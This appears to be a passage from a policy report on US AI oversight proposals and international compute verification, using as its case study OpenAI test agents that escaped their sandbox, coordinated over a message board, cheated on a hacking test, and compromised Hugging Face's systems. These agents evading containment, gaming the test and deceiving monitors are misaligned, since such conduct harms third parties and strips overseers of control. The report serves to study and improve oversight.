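A model's size is a poor guide to its behaviour. CyberScoop reports that the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but that OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. On a form that covered only compute, the two models would have looked alike. The form should also cover what the developer trained the model to do after the main training run, since this training shapes much of the model's behaviour and may use little compute.

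With a good reporting form, a regulator could have known by late June that OpenAI was testing an unusually persistent model with some safeguards turned off, but it would have had no sign that agents were escaping. At best, the report might have led an official to ask how OpenAI contained the agents, and OpenAI would probably have given a reassuring answer that it believed at the time.

Thresholds keep this burden off small firms, but a poorly chosen threshold can also exempt large developers. The Kill Switch Act would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earn at least $500 million a year, so it would not cover a rich laboratory that trained an enormous model but sold nothing. The FRONTIER Act avoids this gap by using a compute threshold.

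### Incident reports and when the clock starts

House Democrats want both safety incidents and misalignment reported within 48 hours of detection, according to the National Law Review. Misalignment here means that an AI system pursues something its developer did not intend. The Kill Switch Act would allow 15 days. The table applies both deadlines to the Hugging Face case, counting each from a different event.

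| Event that starts the clock | Report due after 48 hours | Report due after 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: staff notice forbidden internet access | 28 May | 10 June |
| 27 June: staff trace an alert to the test | 29 June | 12 July |
| 5 July: staff confirm that agents took over the server | 7 July | 20 July |
| 20 July: OpenAI links its agents to Hugging Face | 22 July | 4 August |

Agents began compromising Hugging Face's main systems on 11 July. A regulator would have been informed before then under a 48-hour rule if any of the three earlier events had been reportable, but under a 15-day rule only if the events of May had been. A report on 22 July would have been too late to be useful, because OpenAI had disclosed the incident publicly the day before. Which events must be reported therefore matters more than how long developers have to report them. Counting from 27 June instead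 of 20 July would bring the report forward by 23 days, while cutting the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours would bring it forward by 13.

Cantwell's framework has a promising list of reportable incidents. It includes loss of control over autonomous agents and failures of critical safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The server takeover that OpenAI's staff confirmed on 5 July would very likely qualify as one or both. The Kill Switch Act, by contrast, leaves out incidents during structured testing, so OpenAI could have argued that it did not have to report an incident in a test that was still running.

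If a broad list required an urgent notice about every unintended way a model found to score well in training, the agency would soon stop reading the notices. OpenAI says that models often find such tricks, and METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. A law could follow the same division, requiring urgent reports when an agent gets past a security barrier and a regular summary of everything else.

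If the reporting deadline starts when a company detects an incident, companies also have an incentive not to look for incidents, since a developer that reads fewer of its agents' logs has less to report. Besides requiring developers to keep logs, lawmakers could count the deadline from when a competent company would have noticed the incident.

An early report might not have given the regulator enough time to prevent the attack. It would have arrived on 7 July at the latest, the day OpenAI restarted its tests, and few agencies could study such a report and act within four days. The duty to report might have had an effect sooner inside OpenAI. The company says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. An executive who had to sign a legal notice would have had good reason to ask about the agents' messages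 to one another.

A single agency receiving every company's reports could have saved a little more time. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later the two companies compared the stolen login details they had found and realised they were probably investigating the same attack. An agency that already had OpenAI's report might have made the connection when Hugging Face announced its breach. That would have been too late to prevent the breach at Hugging Face, but on 19 July agents were still breaking further into OpenAI's systems.

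Trahan's CLAIM Act would support reporting with the threat of a lawsuit. It would make developers liable when an AI system causes harm by doing something that would be unlawful for a person to do, such as breaking into another company's computers. If a company might have to pay for such damage, its on-call staff would probably be quicker to stop a test. Liability can also make people careful about what they write down, which is a reason to pair it with a duty to keep logs.

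### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Unlike an embedded evaluator, who stays with a developer, an auditor visits to check the developer's claims. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would license competing private organisations to review whether developers adequately reduce catastrophic risks, and could revoke the licence of any that did poor work. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this model, argues that these organisations can improve their methods faster than Congress can rewrite a law.

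Whether auditors find a problem depends on when they look. Cantwell wants independent audits before a model's release, but OpenAI never planned to release the model that led the attack, so no such audit would have taken place. A yearly audit of the company's test environments might have come at the right time or months too late.

Simple questions would have given an auditor who visited in June enough cause for concern, even without finding the unknown software flaws that the agents later exploited. Many of the agents shared one set of login details for the server, and no one responsible for security was following what they wrote there. The test itself was also a hazard because, by METR's estimate, 30–40% of its target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way, so agents that kept trying had only unintended ways left.

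An embedded evaluator would have had the best chance of noticing the problem in May, when OpenAI's own team did, and could have reported it to someone outside the company, which OpenAI's staff had no duty to do. But embedding an evaluator is only useful if they can read agents' logs and have the right to tell a regulator what the logs contain.

The METR and Redwood review shows what outside investigators can do and how they depend on the company they are investigating. Two METR staff and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, according to METR's statement in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and showed how the cheating spread. But under their agreement with OpenAI, they did not assess the effectiveness of its safeguards or the quality of its own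 investigation. They looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July, so the warnings of May and June were outside their scope.

In the forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, one commenter said that nobody should call the review independent, because OpenAI could redact it and refuse to invite the reviewers back. METR took no payment and said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted, but the reviewers were still using about $400,000 worth of computing at OpenAI's expense. The commenter's suspicion is a reason for a regulator, rather than the developer, to set the scope of an investigation, even though it doesn't show that the reviewers softened anything.

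#### Who pays the auditor

Auditors who depend on a company for their fees have a reason to please it. This has long been a problem in financial auditing, where companies still choose and pay the firms that check their accounts. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's books until shortly before Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress responded the next year by creating a board to inspect auditors and banning audit firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The FRONTIER Act's revocable licences resemble that solution.

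It may be better if companies don't choose their own auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in which some factories' pollution auditors were assigned at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and had some of their readings rechecked by other inspectors. Those auditors were far less likely to pass a factory that broke the limit, and the factories then polluted less. AI developers could similarly pay into a fund, and a public body could assign the auditor. The reform would carry over well, although judging a frontier model is much harder than measuring smoke.

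Nuclear power is monitored more strictly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at each working plant, and they can enter the control room unannounced. Plant owners pay for much of this through fees, but they don't pick the inspectors, and the commission moves inspectors to other plants after some years to keep them from becoming too friendly with the staff. An AI evaluator stationed at OpenAI in the same way could have asked the company's responders about the June alert while they were still deciding what to do.

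A resident AI evaluator would have to rely on judgment much more often than a nuclear inspector, who works from detailed rules about what a safe plant looks like and inspects a plant that changes slowly. A developer could reasonably challenge the evaluator's judgment.

#### Secrets, cost and staff

Every outsider with access could leak trade secrets or help someone steal a model's weights, which would give a rival or hostile state the whole model. However, most evaluation does not require a copy of the weights. METR and Redwood worked on OpenAI's premises, and evaluators can question a model on the developer's computers. To protect secrets without letting a company edit the findings, a law could require that the full report go to the regulator and allow cuts only in the public version.

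Security measures can also block an investigation. After the attack, OpenAI encrypted the main model and locked it away, so the reviewers could not run experiments on it, such as testing whether it would have behaved the same way with different instructions. A regulator could require developers to keep such a model in a secure place where authorised investigators can use it.

Cost need not be a serious obstacle to compulsory audits if they apply only to frontier developers. The computing for the METR review cost $400,000, which is 0.08% of annual revenue for a developer that brings in $500 million a year.

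The shortage of specialists is harder to solve. If each of five developers had a resident team of six, the country would need 30 specialists, about as many people as METR employs. Verifiers competing in a market would hire from the same small pool. AI can do some of the reading, and METR used OpenAI's own models, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, to go through the transcripts. But that model had taken part in the attack, and one of the AI analyses did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR found no evidence that this was intentional, but evaluators would still be wise to use models from more than one company and to read some transcripts themselves.

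### Whistleblowers

Employees can tell a regulator what a company left out of its reports. They need protection because a developer can fire them, sue them for breaking a confidentiality agreement, or make them fear losing shares worth more than their salary.

In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because operators were sleeping in the control room. The commission had inspectors at the plant, but it learned of the problem from a tip. Staff at AI developers would similarly know about habits that an evaluator might not see for months.

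Obernolte's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Lieu supports, has been in committee since May 2025 without a vote. In 2026, Utah's legislature considered a broader AI safety bill that would have let whistleblowers sue. The White House sent a letter saying it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, though it may not have singled out the whistleblower provision. The bill then died in the state senate.

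A whistleblower probably would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) refers to earlier alerts in its headline, but OpenAI's account suggests that the people who handled them misjudged the danger. Someone who believes a test can safely continue has no concern to report. Also, only a small number of employees used the main model, so few people were in a position to worry about it.

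Whistleblower protection could have helped only if somebody at OpenAI disagreed with the decision to continue, and there is no public evidence that anyone did. The law would also have had to protect reports of dangers as well as crimes, since allowing a risky test to run may not be illegal. A confidential line to a regulator with technical staff would be more useful for reporting such dangers than a right to sue after being fired. It would also give employees less reason to go to a newspaper, which might publish trade secrets.

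### How much of the research AI does

If AI does much of the work of building AI, a developer's models could improve too quickly for yearly audits to keep up. Trahan's reworked FRONTIER Act would therefore require developers to disclose recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, and to have it audited. Cantwell would add unsafe self-improvement to the incidents developers must report.

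The obvious thing to disclose is the share of research that AI does, but this says little about speed. Suppose AI does a share a of the work s times as fast as people could, while the rest takes as long as before. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − a) + a/s).

To judge how much AI speeds up a company's work, a regulator would need to know what share of the work the AI does and how much faster than people it does it, and preferably how long comparable projects used to take. A company whose AI does half the work ten times as fast as people gets an overall speed-up of about 1.8 times, and so does a company whose AI does 90% of the work twice as fast. If the second company's AI became ten times as fast as people, the overall speed-up would rise to about 5.3 times, with no change in the AI's share of the work.

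Companies have few reasons to measure this accurately. A high figure impresses investors but may lead the regulator to intervene. Rivals can also use it to judge how strong the company is, so there is a good case for reporting it confidentially.

Deciding what should trigger government action is just as difficult. Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of the House, plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until a set of federal safeguards exists, according to Crowell & Moring. Models already write code for their own developers, so such a ban would need to define how much of this help is allowed. A lower level of help could trigger more frequent audits instead, since a mistaken measurement would do less harm if it led to an audit rather than a ban.

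This disclosure would have given a regulator no useful warning about Hugging Face, because it would have described how OpenAI does its research, and the agents were taking a hacking test. A related problem was that people had not read most of what the agents were writing. Disclosure might have helped with that if it also covered how much a developer uses AI to supervise other AI.

### Power to halt a model

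OpenAI could have stopped the test on 27 June but did not. It took the server offline on 5 July, but started testing again two days later. It did not understand what the agents were doing. A government with the legal power to stop the test but no better information would probably have let it run too.

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Because the power covers internal use, it could apply to an unreleased model during a test. But no official could have found such a risk on 7 July, when the known damage was to OpenAI's own server. Even the attack may not have met that high standard.

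Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have milder powers that it can use earlier. If the law had required a report by 7 July and let officials keep the tests paused until OpenAI explained how its agents had been communicating, the agents might never have reached Hugging Face. OpenAI would have lost a few days or weeks of testing. The regulator would also have needed enough skilled people to see the importance of the report at once, and no American agency has shown that it has them.

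The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to be able to slow, restrict or shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the department could start by limiting access or one ability before ordering a full shutdown. It could act if a system's unintended behaviour caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. It could also act if a system resisted a shutdown instruction, hid its actions from monitoring or pursued a goal its developer never intended. The company would carry out the order, and officials could check compliance by audit or inspection.

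Several of those triggers resemble what OpenAI's agents did, and Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. But the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing. The main model met neither condition while it was in the sandbox. A lawyer could argue that an attack on another company is no longer a test, but OpenAI had still never offered the model to anyone. Because of the incident, Suhas Subramanyam, another House Democrat, has asked for new language on containing AI in the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). That act may be a better place to cover incidents like this one.

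A required shutdown function could still have been useful after the attack, because a developer that had to prove in advance that it could stop a model would need to know where all its copies were. OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models involved, but on 29 July it found another version still running.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, doubts that the government could use such a power fast enough to solve a real emergency. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he calls it "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways". He also warns that companies might do only what the rules require and stop competing on safety. The Hugging Face case supports his point about speed, because the attack ended before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. His point about competition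 is weaker here. Competition had not led OpenAI to read its agents' messages, so a rule requiring it to do so would have raised its safety standard.

Licensing would require developers to get permission in advance. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a proposal modelled on the supervision of national banks. An AI company would need a public charter, renewed every 10 years. Its executives would certify its safety every quarter under penalty of perjury, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. Jayapal, a Democratic member of the House, has published a framework but no bill.

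Approval before release would again have missed a model that OpenAI never intended to release. The quarterly certificates might have helped more, since an executive who risks prosecution for a false statement will ask harder questions. A licence would have to apply to training and testing to cover the July tests, much as a nuclear operator needs permission to run a reactor at all. Developers run so many tests that officials would have to license the whole test environment to avoid delaying each one.

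The objections to licensing are stronger than those to reporting. *Reason* blames years of approvals and paperwork for America's lack of a commercial drone industry. An established AI company could also wait for a licence more easily than a newcomer. Licensing would also let the government reward friends and punish critics, a fear that is hard to dismiss after President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive. Written standards, short deadlines for officials and quick court appeals would reduce the danger, but a company that needed its next licence might still hesitate to sue.

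## Could rival countries check each other's AI development?

If the United States and China let each other's inspectors into their data centres, they could probably check whether the other was keeping to a limit on the largest training runs. They would struggle to find a smaller run in a hidden building, and most of the technology for confirming what a chip has computed is still at the research stage. So far the two governments have agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other about serious incidents and to keep humans involved in major military operations, but neither has accepted a limit that the other could verify.

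### What an agreement would have to check

Suppose both countries promise not to train a model with more than 10^26 operations unless it passes agreed safety tests. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the job of checking such a promise into four questions:

- Did the other country describe its declared training runs truthfully?
- Did those runs follow the rules?
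- Did its known data centres do any other large computing job in secret?
- Does it have large data centres that it hasn't declared?

A country that wants to cheat will do so wherever the checks are weakest. If inspectors would spot a false declaration 95% of the time but a hidden data centre only 30% of the time, the country would build the data centre, and the checks on declarations wouldn't help.

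Most proposals rely on tracking computing power because the other ingredients of AI are harder to follow. Electricity has many other uses, and an algorithm fits on a memory stick. Advanced chips, however, are physical objects that come from very few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore count most new chips at a handful of factories.

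### How visible is a large training run?

The run of 10^26 operations that would take 50,000 chips about two months requires 2.9 million chip-days, so about 32,000 chips could finish it in 90 days. This assumes chips about as fast as the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts (MW), so 32,000 would draw about 32 MW, roughly as much as 27,000 American homes.

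| Size of run (operations) | Chips needed for 90 days | Power | Could a satellite spot the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 320 MW | Almost certainly |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 32 MW | Probably, unless the owner disguised it |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 3 MW | Probably not |
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.3 MW | No |

Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a ceiling on training, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The level of the ceiling largely determines how intrusive the checks must be, since the hardware for a run of 10^24 operations would fit in about three shipping containers. A cheater could also make a larger run harder to detect by using fewer chips for longer. With 10,000 chips, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 290 days and draw only 10 MW, about the least that satellites can reliably detect.

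### The methods, from least to most intrusive

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil and colleagues sort ten methods by how much access they require. Some work without the other country's permission, while others need its help.

| Method | What it can show | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| **Satellite images** | Where the large data centres are | In use |
| **Electricity records** | Heavy, steady power use that nobody has explained | Utilities have the data, but no AI agreement uses them |
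| **Chip registers and location checks** | Where each chip is and who owns it | Tracking software exists, but an international register is only a proposal |
| **Data-centre inspections** | How many chips a site has, and of what kind | Feasible now, with long experience from arms control |
| **Records and sensors** | What the chips computed | Researchers have tested some parts, but nobody has built a full system |
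| **Interviews and whistleblowers** | Hidden sites and false records | Familiar from other fields, but not yet part of any AI agreement |

#### Satellites and electricity

Satellite images reveal data centres mainly through their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs rows of cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual for a building that small. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. The evidence for a 10 MW detection limit comes from a single open-source program, which found every data centre above that size in its test and missed all four below it. Four misses are weak evidence for the limit, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

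Electricity records can help a country find a rival's data centres because, unlike most offices, data centres use nearly as much power at night as during the day. But cryptocurrency mines and refrigerated warehouses have the same pattern, and the records belong to utilities in the country under suspicion. A data centre with its own gas turbines wouldn't appear in the records.

#### Chip registers and location checks

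A register would record each advanced chip's owner and location from the factory until its destruction. A register started now would leave out many existing chips. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, but that on the order of a million would remain unaccounted for. Those chips would be enough for about 31 simultaneous runs of 10^26 operations if they were as fast as H100s and one country held them all.

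Software can check a chip's location by timing a reply. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a round trip of less than 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. This method could confirm that a chip in Singapore wasn't in Beijing. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because the network may have caused the delay.

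Knowing where a chip is doesn't show who is using it either. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, some Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres abroad instead of buying the chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests auditing how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer, but classes this as a new method that no export regime uses yet.

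#### Inspections

Inspectors can count a data centre's chips, compare them with the register and return at short notice to check that none are missing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as possible today, although they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare call for on-site inspectors, including one in a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

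A visitor who sees 50,000 chips running can't tell whether they are training a medical model or a cyberweapon. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) acknowledge that many of the ideal technical solutions don't exist yet, but argue that more physical access can often make up for the gap. In the extreme case, inspectors could watch the owner switch the chips off and keep checking that they stay off.

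#### Records of what a chip computed

The best-known proposal for seeing what chips have done comes from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is the name of an AI model). It would work as follows:

1. From time to time, each chip saves a digital fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory. The fingerprint changes if the model does, but nobody can reconstruct the model from it.
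2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, read their fingerprints and ask for the matching records.
4. Both sides rerun part of the training on secure computers to confirm that the record produces the fingerprint.

A fingerprint with no valid record would point to a secret run. Inspectors wouldn't need to read every chip. If a run used a share f of a country's chips and inspectors sampled n of them, the chance of picking at least one of the guilty chips would be about

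1 − (1 − f)^n.

Suppose a country has declared a million chips and secretly uses 32,000 of them, or 3.2%. Inspectors who sampled 100 chips would have a 96% chance of catching it. For a run of 10^25 operations, which needs only 3,200 chips, that chance would fall to 27%, and inspectors would have to sample about 1,000 chips to restore it to 96%. These figures assume that the fingerprints have not been falsified and that the chips are on the register.

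The first assumption is harder to secure. Hundreds of thousands of older chips lack the necessary security features, and a country might tamper with its chips or buy chips from a supplier that had secretly built in a way around the rules. A developer might also fake a training record that passes the test. Baker and colleagues expect that countries could evade these technical checks until researchers make substantial progress.

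Separate devices outside the chips would avoid some of these problems. Power meters, for instance, could reveal unexplained computing. If 100,000 chips take 90 days to do work that should take 60, the extra 30 days amount to 3 million chip-days, enough for a secret run of 10^26 operations. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a group of chips and the outside world. Both sides could then compare the recordings with the declared work. Precise measurements might require a sensor on every chip, which would mean millions of devices that both countries would have to trust not to spy on them.

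#### Interviews and whistleblowers

Training a frontier model typically involves hundreds of people, any of whom could reveal a secret project. As a rough example, if 200 people know about it and each has an independent 1% chance of telling an inspector, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If only 20 people know, the chance is 18%. A government hiding a project would therefore keep the group small and choose loyal staff, and it will need fewer people as AI does more of the research.

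Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors meet employees regularly and in person, so that a country can't easily stop someone from talking to them. Reporting to a foreign inspector is much more dangerous than reporting a company to its own government, because an engineer in either country who revealed a secret military project could go to prison for espionage. The agreement would need to make such reports legal, and employees would need to believe that their government would honor the agreement.

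### How a country might get around the checks

#### More efficient training

Better algorithms would weaken a treaty's fixed ceiling on compute, just as they weaken the thresholds in domestic laws. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that needs 32,000 chips today would need 4,000 in three years. The data centre required would become hard to spot by satellite before the end of the second year, and by the end of the third it would draw about 4 MW. Lowering the ceiling would bring many more companies and much smaller sites under the treaty.

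For this reason, Baker and colleagues don't expect verification to keep a capability out of reach forever. They think governments could use it to monitor the most advanced models while preparing defences against abilities that will later become cheap. This is a more modest aim than preventing dangerous AI, but a few years' warning could greatly help a hospital or power company with old software.

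#### Many small sites

A developer could divide the 32,000 chips among 32 sites, each with 1,000 chips and drawing about 1 MW. From above, the sites would look like ordinary commercial buildings. The developer would need training methods that tolerate slow connections between sites, as well as more staff, buildings and data links, and each of these could reveal the project. Because the developer would still need 32,000 chips, a good register would detect this arrangement better than a satellite would.

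#### Chips that are already missing

Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If they were all as fast as an H100, they could do about 14 runs of 10^26 operations at once. The chips are probably scattered among many buyers, so the danger is smaller than that number suggests. But their owners have good reason to hide them, so China could hardly give inspectors a complete list.

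A state could also disguise a large site or put it underground. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) investigates whether a state could hide one on the seabed. It isn't clear that a country could build there on the scale needed to train a frontier model. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a well-hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

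#### Dangers that compute doesn't measure

Counting chips would have revealed little about the attack on Hugging Face, because the main problem was how OpenAI contained and supervised its agents. To learn whether a rival's test environments were secure, a country would have to rely more on inspectors and employees than on satellites. Verification also comes too late once a dangerous model exists, because anyone with its weights can copy them without a trace, and running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

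### Checking without giving away secrets

An inspector who could read a rival's model weights could steal the model. One solution is to put both the model and the inspector's test inside a computer that neither side can look into. The computer runs the test and reveals only whether the model passed. Some AI chips already have a security feature for this, called Confidential Computing, and the UK's AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues suspect that skilled attackers could break current versions. A simpler alternative is a small data centre where the inspecting country secures the computers, while the inspected country guards the building and controls what leaves it.

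Military projects are harder to inspect. Governments may refuse to say which data centres their armed forces use, let alone admit foreigners. But the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were and escorted each other's inspectors there. They accepted the risk because they got the same access in return. An AI agreement would similarly require American companies to admit Chinese inspectors, or at least inspectors China trusted. Many Americans who support checks on China would probably object.

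Verification could also help a government exert control at home. If it can see what every large data centre is computing, it could misuse that information against critics or competitors, and a remote off switch would be worse. Limiting the checks to thousands of chips at a time and requiring both countries to approve any shutdown would reduce this danger.

### Lessons from nuclear and chemical weapons

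The Biological Weapons Convention is an arms agreement without inspections. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

Inspections of declared sites aren't enough either. Before the Gulf War of 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear facilities while Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium for a bomb. The agency later gained wider rights to visit undeclared sites. It also receives information from national intelligence services, which have often learned of violations first. Even a perfect system for checking AI chips could miss secret development if it covered only the chips that countries declared.

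Inspectors can also watch a factory gate. Under a 1987 missile treaty, Soviet and later Russian inspectors spent 13 years outside a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah, while Americans monitored a missile plant in Votkinsk, Russia. Inspectors could count new AI chips in much the same way. But the most important chip factories are in Taiwan, which China claims, so the United States and China might disagree about who had the right to station inspectors there.

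Private companies make and use chemicals for ordinary business, as they do with AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows routine inspections of industrial plants but limits what inspectors may see to protect trade secrets. It also lets a member demand an inspection of any suspicious site at short notice, but no member used that right in the treaty's first 25 years. Publicly accusing another government is politically risky, so an AI agreement would probably need frequent random inspections that don't imply an accusation. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and let inspectors oversee the destruction of its declared stockpile, yet investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017.

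AI development is harder to check than nuclear weapons development in several ways. Enriching uranium leaves particles that an inspector can collect with a cloth, but a finished computation leaves no such particles. The compute needed for a given AI model keeps falling, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics and changes little. AI models can also be copied, unlike plutonium. Nuclear inspectors have had decades to improve their methods, while research on verifying AI agreements mostly dates from 2023 or later.

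An opponent of an agreement could reasonably conclude that the United States would keep its promises while China cheated. That danger is real for small or well-hidden training runs, but it is smaller for runs of 10^27 operations, which need hundreds of thousands of chips. An agreement that covered only the largest projects would therefore be easier to defend. Each country would have to be confident that it could catch a violation large enough to change who was ahead, but it would not have to trust the other's honesty.

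### Chip tracking in the American defence bill

Congress may soon put location checks to a practical test. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

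- **The Chip Security Act** would have the Commerce Department require a way to track or take stock of advanced AI chips that go abroad.
- **The AI Overwatch Act** would stop sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and others as powerful. Eastland says that the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe an earlier revision that made it permanent.
- **The Match Act** would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to limit sales of chipmaking machines to China.

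The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic member of the House and a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing. Later, on 30 November, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use software that can track its chips for US government audits, which supports Foster's account.

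Much depends on how the Commerce Department uses the law. Rehman, who admits to having no legal experience, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the March 2026 text let the department choose "periodic" audits and gave it up to a year to set the requirement. A smuggler who knew the audit dates could move the chips back for the day.

A former member of Congress argues against all three bills in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, to keep the technology from China's military. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, and the American industry suffered. He fears the same will happen with chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

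This objection is serious for verification as well as trade, because an American tracker on an American chip reveals nothing about Huawei's chips. Even if each Huawei chip did only a quarter of an H100's work, those 572,000 chips could handle four runs of 10^26 operations at once. China may also regard the trackers as espionage. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that the company's chips had hidden functions for tracking them or switching them off.

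*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* argues that export enforcement could test methods for later international agreements. That seems right about the technology, since engineers would learn how often location checks fail and how smugglers defeat them. But one country imposes export controls on another, so enforcing them is poor preparation for a system that both countries must accept.

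### The US-China dialogue

The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on 25 September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. Super intelligence is President Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council confirmed the dialogue the next day, calling it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both governments said they would discuss AI's risks and benefits and create a channel for reporting incidents. The White House promised the next exchange by November, and China said it would take place in November.

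It is unclear whether that exchange happened as a separate meeting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, including by sharing good practice for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. China's state news agency said Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). The governments may regard the summit as the promised exchange, but talks between presidents are a poor substitute for a meeting of technical experts.

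The main AI result Bessent reported from Shenzhen was an understanding that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement after the talks mentioned it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The understanding would also be almost impossible to verify, because satellite photos of a missile launcher can't show whether an officer considered the order or simply approved a computer's recommendation.

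The incident channel is more practical, though the US and China haven't agreed on what should trigger a warning. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A case like the OpenAI agent's entry into Australia's Medicare portal would meet Triolo's test if it happened in China, but probably not Chan's.

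Expectations for anything larger are low. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship currently allows. Trump has said he opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI, and an agreement that allowed inspectors would be hard to reconcile with that.

Even the incident channel depends on better domestic oversight. Triolo says both governments would first need to require their big AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no federal law requiring this, so American officials could warn China mainly about incidents that developers had chosen to disclose.

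## Whom would people trust to oversee AI, and would stronger oversight raise trust?

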